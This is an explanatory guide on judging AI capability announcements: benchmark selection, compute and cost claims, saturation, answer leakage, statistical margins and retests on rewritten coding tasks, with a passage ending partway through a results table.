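# How to evaluate claims of AI capability from compute, benchmarks and cost

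## What an AI capability announcement claims

An AI capability announcement is a public statement in which a company or laboratory reports what a new model can do. It usually appears as a blog post or press release on the day the model comes out, and it gives the model's score on one or more standard tests. Sometimes the company also reports the computing power and chips used for the model, or a cost. The company often comments as well on the state of the technology or on what governments should do. Each of these is a separate claim, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

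An announcement can combine claims about ability and hardware in one sentence. In October 2026 the Chinese company iFlytek released a model named Spark-X2.6. According to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026), the company said that the model had achieved breakthroughs in coding and agentic work (work in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools) on fully domestic computing infrastructure. The model also runs on a domestic cluster of 10,000 chips, but that cluster is for using the finished model, so it is not evidence of where iFlytek trained it.

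Researchers once learned of AI capability results mainly from peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) surveys the tests that 11 developers highlighted in 2025. It argues that researchers, like the public, now learn of results largely from press releases and company blogs. It also considers it unlikely that the highlighted tests reflect everything a company ran internally. Journal referees can ask for missing results before a paper appears, but blog posts have no referees, so readers have to check for omissions themselves.

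### The parts of an announcement and their terms

The model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which get their values from data rather than from a programmer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Some models use only a portion of their parameters for each token. Spark-X2.6, for example, has 293 billion parameters but uses 30 billion per token. A model also differs from a product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A score for the system may not hold for the model alone.

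A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks date back to the late 1950s, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that they grew out of common sense and intuition and followed no scientific principles. They have still influenced the direction of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two turning points. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the leading AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and interest returned.

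People use the word "benchmark" for several things at once. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates the set of tasks, the scoring rule, the public comparison between models and, sometimes, a threshold for a decision. A company can report the score correctly and still choose a flattering comparison. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan describes how Anthropic compared its new Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since updated GPT-4, and the newer version beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think the overall impression was badly wrong, since Claude 3 was slightly better in his own use. He finds that, in general, specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, while headline claims often mislead.

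A model takes a test through a harness, also known as a scaffold, which is the software that sets its prompts, tools and memory. Whoever runs the test also decides how many attempts the model gets at each task, how long it may reason, and who or what grades the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to record all of this along with the exact model version and the company that served it, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. These choices can raise or lower a score. A prompt that suits the model badly hides abilities it has. An evaluator who adjusts the prompts on the same questions that later supply the score will tend to inflate it, a mistake the guidance ranks among the most common and consequential.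 As of early 2026, consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* from NIST, the US standards institute.

"Compute" is short for computational resources, and people use it for both the hardware and the amount of calculation. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the work done, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. A reader needs to know which of them a large number refers to.

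Models need compute for both training and inference. During training, developers feed a model huge numbers of examples and adjust its parameters when its output differs from the target output. Bengio and colleagues say the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or do tasks. To process each token, the chips do a multiplication and an addition with roughly every active parameter, which comes to about 60 billion FLOP per token for Spark-X2.6. Training repeats that calculation across all the training text and also requires computation to adjust the parameters.

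Generating one token takes little compute, but answering a hard problem can take a lot. Many recent models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on mathematics and science questions when they can use more tokens for this reasoning. A company that reports a high score but only the training compute therefore leaves out the inference compute used to achieve it.

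A cost figure might cover the final training run (the one that produced the released model), the whole project, or running the model on the benchmark's questions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a claim of a few million attracts attention.

The conclusion drawn from an announcement is the part least directly supported by measurements, and it often comes from someone other than the developer. In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported it as the largest Chinese model trained on domestic hardware. A week later, *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) carried a summary line stating that Huawei's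 chips had "just proved they can train frontier-scale AI models". If Meituan's account of the hardware is right, the completed training run shows that such a run is possible. The coding scores don't show how long the run took, what it cost or whether other companies could repeat it, and those questions remain open.

### An invented announcement

Suppose a company announces, "Our model scores 90%, was trained for $5 million on domestic chips, and shows that rule X must change." A careful reader would ask at least these questions.

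1. Which version of the model did the company test, and can the public use that version? Did it run alone or as part of a system with search and other tools?
2. On which benchmark did it score 90%, and how many tasks does that benchmark have? What do people score, and what do rival models score in their current versions? Did the company run other benchmarks and leave them out?
3. Did the model's training data contain the questions or the answers?
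4. What harness did the company use, how many attempts did the model get, and how many tokens did it spend? Who graded the answers?
5. What does the $5 million cover? Does it include failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips? Could an outsider check it against any accounts?
6. Did every stage of training take place on domestic chips? How many chips were there, how fast are they and how long did they run? Did the model learn from the outputs of a stronger model that somebody trained on other hardware?
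7. What was rule X for, and does anything in the announcement bear on that purpose? Who would gain from the change?

The answers are largely independent, so the score may be accurate even if the cost is misleading, or the reverse. The last clause also depends on an unstated premise about what an export rule was meant to do. Suppose rule X restricts the export of advanced chips. If it was based on the assumption that no capable model could be built with domestic chips, a true announcement would weaken the case for it. If it was meant only to make such models slower and more expensive to produce, the same facts would not affect the case for it, and the relevant evidence would be what the model would have cost without the rule.

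### Once, reliably, and in general

A reader who accepts the 90% figure could still conclude from it that the system has done a task once, that it does such tasks reliably, or that it can do this kind of work in general. These conclusions require different amounts of evidence.

One verified success shows that a system has done a task once, which is enough for some purposes. A mathematical proof, for example, is correct however many failed attempts came before it, although the cost of producing it should include those attempts.

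An average score doesn't show how reliable a model is, so measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same tasks. For example, two models could both average 90% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A solves the same 90 tasks every time and never solves the other ten, while Model B has a 90% chance of solving any task, independently at each attempt. If both models attempt every task five times, Model A solves the same 90 on all five attempts. Model B solves practically all 100 at least once but only about 59 on all five attempts, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. A company that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would report close to 100% for Model B, while a customer who needs the right result every time would see about 59%.

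*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this called outcome consistency. It takes the success rate *p* over repeated runs of each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. A task that a model always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half of the time scores 0. Model A would score 1. Model B, which succeeds in nine of ten runs of each task, would score 0.64.

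Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer-service tasks. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how it picks its words. Even so, consistency was low for all the models, which often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Accuracy rose over two years, but there were only small gains in overall reliability, which also includes how well a model copes with reworded instructions and predicts its own failures. The study used only two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness might give different results. The practical point does not depend on the exact figures. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant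 whose work a person checks but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

How impressive a system looks also depends on the success rate required. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer models have surpassed both figures, but a company can still choose which success rate to use for its headline number.

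Whether a test result shows that a system can do a kind of work in general depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define that ability precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone may claim from the result. A high score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but it is not enough to show that the model can run a research project, which also involves choosing which questions to study and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

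A score on one task is also a poor guide to performance on similar tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged", and cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. In another study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The code would have passed a benchmark that checks only whether code runs. Koyejo therefore recommends asking which decision a score is valid for. A development team can use a rough score to choose between two versions of its own model, and loses some time if the score is misleading. A regulator using the same score to decide whether a system is safe to release needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could harm other people.

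### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Surveys of many announcements can show which benchmarks companies choose and how often two companies report the same one. They can expose selective reporting across an industry, but not whether a particular score is right. Checking a score requires running the test again, preferably with new questions that cannot have been in the model's training data, and estimating how much of the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. Controlled experiments hold the model fixed and change one feature of the test, such as the harness or the token budget. They separate the model's contribution to the score from that of the set-up, and can show that a test understated the model's capability as well as that it overstated it.

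Claims about compute, chips and money need other methods. The number of chips, their speed and the length of a training run limit the total FLOP available, so a physical estimate can show that a stated training run is plausible or impossible, but not that it took place as described. Financial accounts can show what a stated sum includes. The running cost of a correct result has to be measured, including the cost of failed attempts.

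Results outside benchmarks are the most direct evidence of whether a system can do useful work. A computer-checked proof settles that one result, a test by an independent body removes the developer's control over the conditions, and a field trial measures what happens when people use the system in their jobs. Knowing who gains from a claim helps a reader decide which figures to check first, but a company that profits from a number may still have reported it correctly.

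## Surveys of announcements: which benchmarks are chosen

A company with a new model can choose from hundreds of benchmarks, and its announcement shows only the results it picked. Comparing many announcements shows how much these choices differ.

Baack and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks that AI developers cited in their 2025 model announcements. They chose 11 developers that ranked high in a public comparison of chatbots and appeared in Stanford University's AI Index: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They read the main press release or blog post for each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark cited in it. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of these announcements, and 231 benchmarks overall.

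Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. Two announcements therefore often have few tests in common, which gives readers little basis for comparing the models.

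Developers also gave the same test different labels. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

A growing share of benchmark authors work in industry. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and industry's share was 64.5% among those that Western developers highlighted. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. Such a score may be accurate, but the developer knew the test's format before its rivals did and decided when to publish the test.

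The survey is better evidence that developers report different benchmarks than that they hide poor results. Some of the models it covers generate images, audio or video, and their tests would be useless to a developer of text models. The 63.2% also counts every benchmark once, so a test with a single mention has the same weight as AIME 2025. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release, so a score missing from the blog post may have been public elsewhere. They covered only one year, and a single author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the result. Most importantly, outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran but didn't report, so the survey can't show how much better the selection made any model look.

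### How many wins selection can produce

Choosing which benchmarks to report can make a model look better than an equally able rival. Suppose two equally able models are compared on 20 benchmarks and a coin toss decides the winner of each. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of results. A given developer wins four benchmarks or fewer in 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 of them, or about 0.6%, so it has at least five wins to report about 99.4% of the time. Both developers have at least five wins about 98.8% of the time, and each could then publish a table of five real wins over the other.

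A weaker model can often do the same. If it has a 30% chance of winning each of 20 benchmarks, it will win at least five about 76% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the benchmarks are independent, but real ones are not. A model that wins one coding test will probably do well on the next. In the extreme case, a single coin toss decides all 20 benchmarks, and a developer has at least five wins only half of the time. If the benchmarks fall into two groups of ten, with the same winner throughout each group, the figure is 75%. With four groups of five, it is about 94%. Correlation makes five wins harder to find. It also makes them easier to discount as evidence of general capability, because they tend to come from the same area, such as coding.

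The correlation between the results of two close rivals is harder to estimate. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares model rankings across tests and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But some of those tests cover models released years apart, and Epoch notes that this spread raises the correlations. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test. Two equally able models have no such gap, so their results are probably less correlated than 0.73 suggests, which would give each developer more room to choose which benchmarks to report.

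### From a GPQA score to "graduate-level reasoning"

Selection affects which scores a reader sees. Interpreting a score is a separate problem, even when a company reports all its results. For example, a company might report 90% on GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark in the 2025 survey, and write that its model has "graduate-level reasoning".

The test consists of difficult science questions, 47% in chemistry, 43% in physics and 10% in biology. Experts wrote them so that non-experts could not easily find the answers online. The creators wanted material for research on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. The company's phrase is accurate only if the model reasoned its way to the answers instead of recalling them, and if such questions represent graduate-level work.

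The assumption about reasoning is hard to check because the creators of the most popular general-knowledge tests distinguish reasoning from knowledge without defining the difference. Baack and colleagues point out that a question can be hard to look up because few people have written about the subject. A model trained on those few texts may be able to answer the question without reasoning.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used benchmark scores to test whether "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. The ranking of models on one reasoning test often resembled the rankings on other reasoning tests no more closely than it resembled those on knowledge tests. A statistical model with a single underlying ability also predicted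 individual answers on the two kinds of test about as well as one with two separate abilities.

When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly pairs of benchmarks would correlate, a shared scoring format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Individual tests could also be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, asks which of two people is strong after stating only that both go to the gym. A prejudiced model may name the man, but so may a model that reasons badly and overlooks the option "not answerable". Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

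These correlations make a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark weak evidence for reasoning in particular. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve at both, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability.

Whether the questions represent graduate-level work depends partly on who is taking the test. A chemistry student who can answer GPQA questions can probably also plan an experiment and read a graph, since people usually learn these skills together, but a model with the same score may not be able to. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most people score near chance on GPQA-type tests and almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

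Tests are often only weakly linked to the claims based on them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The initial pool was 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts examined the remaining papers by hand to choose the final set.

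Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from data that happened to be available, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, students sit the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers.

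The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it is better evidence of how researchers build benchmarks than of which ones companies now put in their announcements. Categorising the papers also required judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many benchmark creators offer little evidence for what their tests measure.

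### Saturation

Even a valid test stops being informative once the best models are close to the highest achievable score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a standard test of new methods for years. Current methods reach about 99.87% on it, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as essentially solved. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that language-model benchmarks usually reach this stage within one to three years.

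*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or above).

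That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. They replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating the results. For example, if the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is about 0.93 (very high) when the test is treated as having 20 questions, but about 0.24 (low) with the full 400. When they used the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a test on which the top five models all score 30% would count as saturated too. The findings that older tests tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so are more robust. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private,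 too few to show whether privacy matters.

A score near the ceiling says little about how far ability has risen, because equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. Epoch describes the relation with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how quickly the score climbs. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%, while a rise from 160 to 170 lifts it from roughly 95% to 99%. The same gain in capability therefore adds 47 points to the headline score in the first case and about four in the second.

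The same curve can exaggerate progress, because a model that enters the steep middle part of a benchmark may double its score after a modest improvement. Test designers can't entirely avoid this. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty detect small differences only within a narrow range of ability, and that varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

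Saturation isn't a flaw in a test if the models really have mastered the task. A company can then say that its model does the task about as well as the test can measure, but one more percentage point doesn't show that its model is ahead.

### What combined indices can correct

A reader could try to avoid both selection and saturation by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is. Epoch can then place a model that took only the hard test on the same scale as one that took only the easy test. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together. The scale is set so that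 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

This deals with saturation fairly well. When models reach the ceiling of one test, harder tests can still distinguish between them, and the overlap between tests keeps the scale continuous. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative.

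Selective reporting is harder to correct. In its explanation of the index, Epoch AI acknowledges that scores from developers' reports may be cherry-picked. It therefore adds results from its own tests and from independently run leaderboards, which are included whether or not the model does well. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible results were missing. The calculation used only the available scores and could not account for a poor result that a company had not published.

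A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The average of the two scores is a poor guide for a customer who wants help with code. The index also depends on which tests go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new information. And if developers train their models to do well on the component tests, the index will overstate those models' capability. Epoch sees some evidence that companies that release their models' weights do this more aggressively, so the index may make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

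Google DeepMind funded the paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch owns the index and publishes its code. Outsiders can rerun the calculation with different benchmarks, which is a more useful check than looking at who funded the paper.

### FrontierMath and the ownership of tests

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for it, but the contract barred Epoch from saying so without OpenAI's permission. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 with a record score on the benchmark, and then disclosed the partnership. It did not explain at that point who owned the problems or who could see them.

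Epoch AI later stated in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still completing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

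In reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the held-back problems.

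None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, but access can help in less direct ways. A developer that can see the problems knows which branches of mathematics to strengthen and what form the answers take, and it can use the test to choose between versions of its model. Rivals without access can't do this, so comparing their models with the owner's is unfair even if the owner keeps its promise. The 50 held-back problems can be used to check for an advantage. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen in full than on equally difficult ones whose solutions the developer lacks, familiarity is a likely reason, although with so few problems chance could also produce a large gap.

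Later disclosure has been better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, leaving 338. Earlier scores therefore come from a noticeably different test, and a company that compares its new model with a rival's older FrontierMath result should say which version each model took.

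Developers may keep citing a benchmark after errors in it are reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another popular benchmark, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that report.

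### Whether rankings hold up when scores do not

Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks benchmarks can be useful. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks are good for finding out which model is better, but that people have wrongly focused on the scores themselves, which mean little outside the test. A model's accuracy on one set of images often fails to carry over to a second, similar set, but the order of the models usually does. Models that did well on the image benchmark ImageNet also did well on many other datasets. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

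If that held for language models, an announcement could rank models correctly even if it misstated what a score of 90% means. Hardt doubts that it holds for them. The older image models all learned from the same training set, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own data, some of which may closely resemble the test. A worse model can then score higher because it was trained on more data like the test. When many tasks are combined into a single ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders.

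Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested the idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52. Leaving ties aside, this means two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Agreement was not much higher among benchmarks that test the same skill, at 0.55 for mathematics.

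They then gave every model the same brief training on practice questions from each benchmark before the test. Average agreement rose to 0.76, so only about 12% of pairs of models changed places. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for mathematics it reached 0.84. Unequal preparation therefore explains much of the disagreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar improvement on two mathematics tests with a method that needs no practice questions from the benchmark.

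The result supports Hardt's argument for models given equal preparation. In announcements, companies publish scores for models with whatever preparation each has had, and outsiders generally can't retrain a closed model to make the preparation equal. The 61 models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were older multiple-choice tests, so the figures may differ for today's leading systems. Scores after equal preparation also show which model would be best after further training, while most customers want to know which is best now.

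A model that leads by a wide margin on several tests from different developers will probably lead on the next one too. But announcements usually compare close competitors released within months of each other, and the ranking of such models can easily change from one benchmark to another.

### Signs of a fair choice

The best protection against selection is to name the tests before anyone knows the results. In the example with 20 coin tosses, a developer could find five wins 99.4% of the time. If it had to name its five benchmarks in advance, it would win all five only about 3% of the time. Companies rarely publish such a list, but the table from a developer's previous release can serve as a substitute. If a test has disappeared since then, it may have become saturated, or the new model may have done badly on it. An independent leaderboard can often show which.

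A fair table also includes some losses. Two equally able models would each win half the benchmarks on average, so a company that claims a narrow lead and shows no losses has probably left some out. Losses are more reassuring on tests that matter for the product's advertised use, because a company can easily include a few on tests that nobody cares about. A company should label results on benchmarks it built or paid for, and show them beside results on tests it did not control.

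The comparison should include the strongest models available on the day of the announcement, with their exact versions and settings. Anthropic did not do this when it compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old GPT-4 scores. If a rival has published no score on a benchmark, the company can run the rival's model itself and describe how it did so, or leave the cell empty and not count it as a win.

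## Retests and statistics: leaked answers, gaming and chance

A company can choose its benchmarks fairly and still publish a misleading score. Its model may have learned the answers in training, or the company may have tested many versions of the model and published the luckiest result. Outsiders can check by running the test again, on the same questions or on new ones. The second score will rarely equal the first, so outsiders also need to know how much two scores can differ by chance.

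### Margins of error

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 85%, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, so the score is consistent with a true success rate of about 80% to 90% on questions of this kind.

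The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score because both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score and the margin of error is about 7 points, so a lead of 85% to 80% could easily be chance.

But two models that take the same test face the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out of the gap. Anyone who has both models' answers can take advantage of this by looking at the questions on which only one model was right. Suppose Model A gets 168 questions right and Model B gets 158. Only A is right on *x* questions, and only B on *y*. The margin of the gap is then

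1.96 × √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) / *n*

If *x* is 12 and *y* is 2, the margin is 3.6 points, compared with 7.5 if we treat the models as independent. The 5-point lead is now larger than its margin. Two equally able models would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time. If *x* were 25 and *y* 15, the lead would be the same, but the margin would be 6.2 points and chance would be a reasonable explanation. Comparing the models question by question helps most when they succeed and fail on mostly the same questions.

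Evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested the model gpt-oss with different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same prompt and settings.

Averaging scores over several runs reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from which 198 questions happen to be on the test. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions and has an even chance on each of the others, so that it averages 85%. The margin of error is 5.0 points for one run and 3.3 for the average of 16 runs, and more runs can't bring it below 3.2. Reducing it further takes more questions, and halving it takes four times as many. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur in every run,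 such as those caused by a wrong answer key.

Many published rankings depend on gaps smaller than these margins. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to distinguish from chance. Some of those models may be better than the ones below them, but readers can't tell which from the scores.

### How answers leak, and how to detect it

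Developers collect much of their training text from public sources, which include benchmark questions, answers and discussions of both. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of contamination. In the milder form, a model trains on a benchmark's practice questions and learns the pattern. After seeing 10,000 similar arithmetic problems, a model may solve the next one by routine, whereas after seeing three it has to work it out. In the more severe form, the training data includes the test questions themselves, so the model can answer from memory.

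Benchmark creators can add a canary string, a unique marker phrase, to their files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. The filter will miss a question that somebody has copied to a blog without the marker.

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reciting test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have finished the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of the programming problems in the benchmark HumanEval, including a typo in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%.

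When *Benchleaking* marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This scoring method underestimates ability. It gives ERNIE 3.7% on HumanEval, although the model could probably have solved many of those short problems without having seen them. The method can also miss contamination, because a model may benefit from a question in its training data without being able to recite it.

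Other tests measure how well a score carries over to questions the model can't have memorised. Evaluators can write new questions in the style of the old ones, but the new set may be harder or easier. They can keep a test private, but outsiders then can't check the quality of the questions, which still pass through the developer's servers when they test a closed model. They can compare results on tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The later tasks can't have leaked into that data, but they may differ in difficulty. Evaluators can also rewrite old tasks, which keeps the difficulty closer to the original as long as the rewriting doesn't add new obstacles.

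### Retests with rewritten tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a natural candidate for such a retest. It has 500 tasks, each a real problem that programmers have already fixed in an open-source Python project. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. The code and the fixes are public, so both may be in the training data.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised these projects by rewording the problem descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part around the bug without changing what it did. They then ran each project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. *Benchleaking* made a similar comparison with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, by repeating an earlier study that had changed the requirements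 or the starting code.

| Model | Tasks | Original score | Score after changes | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
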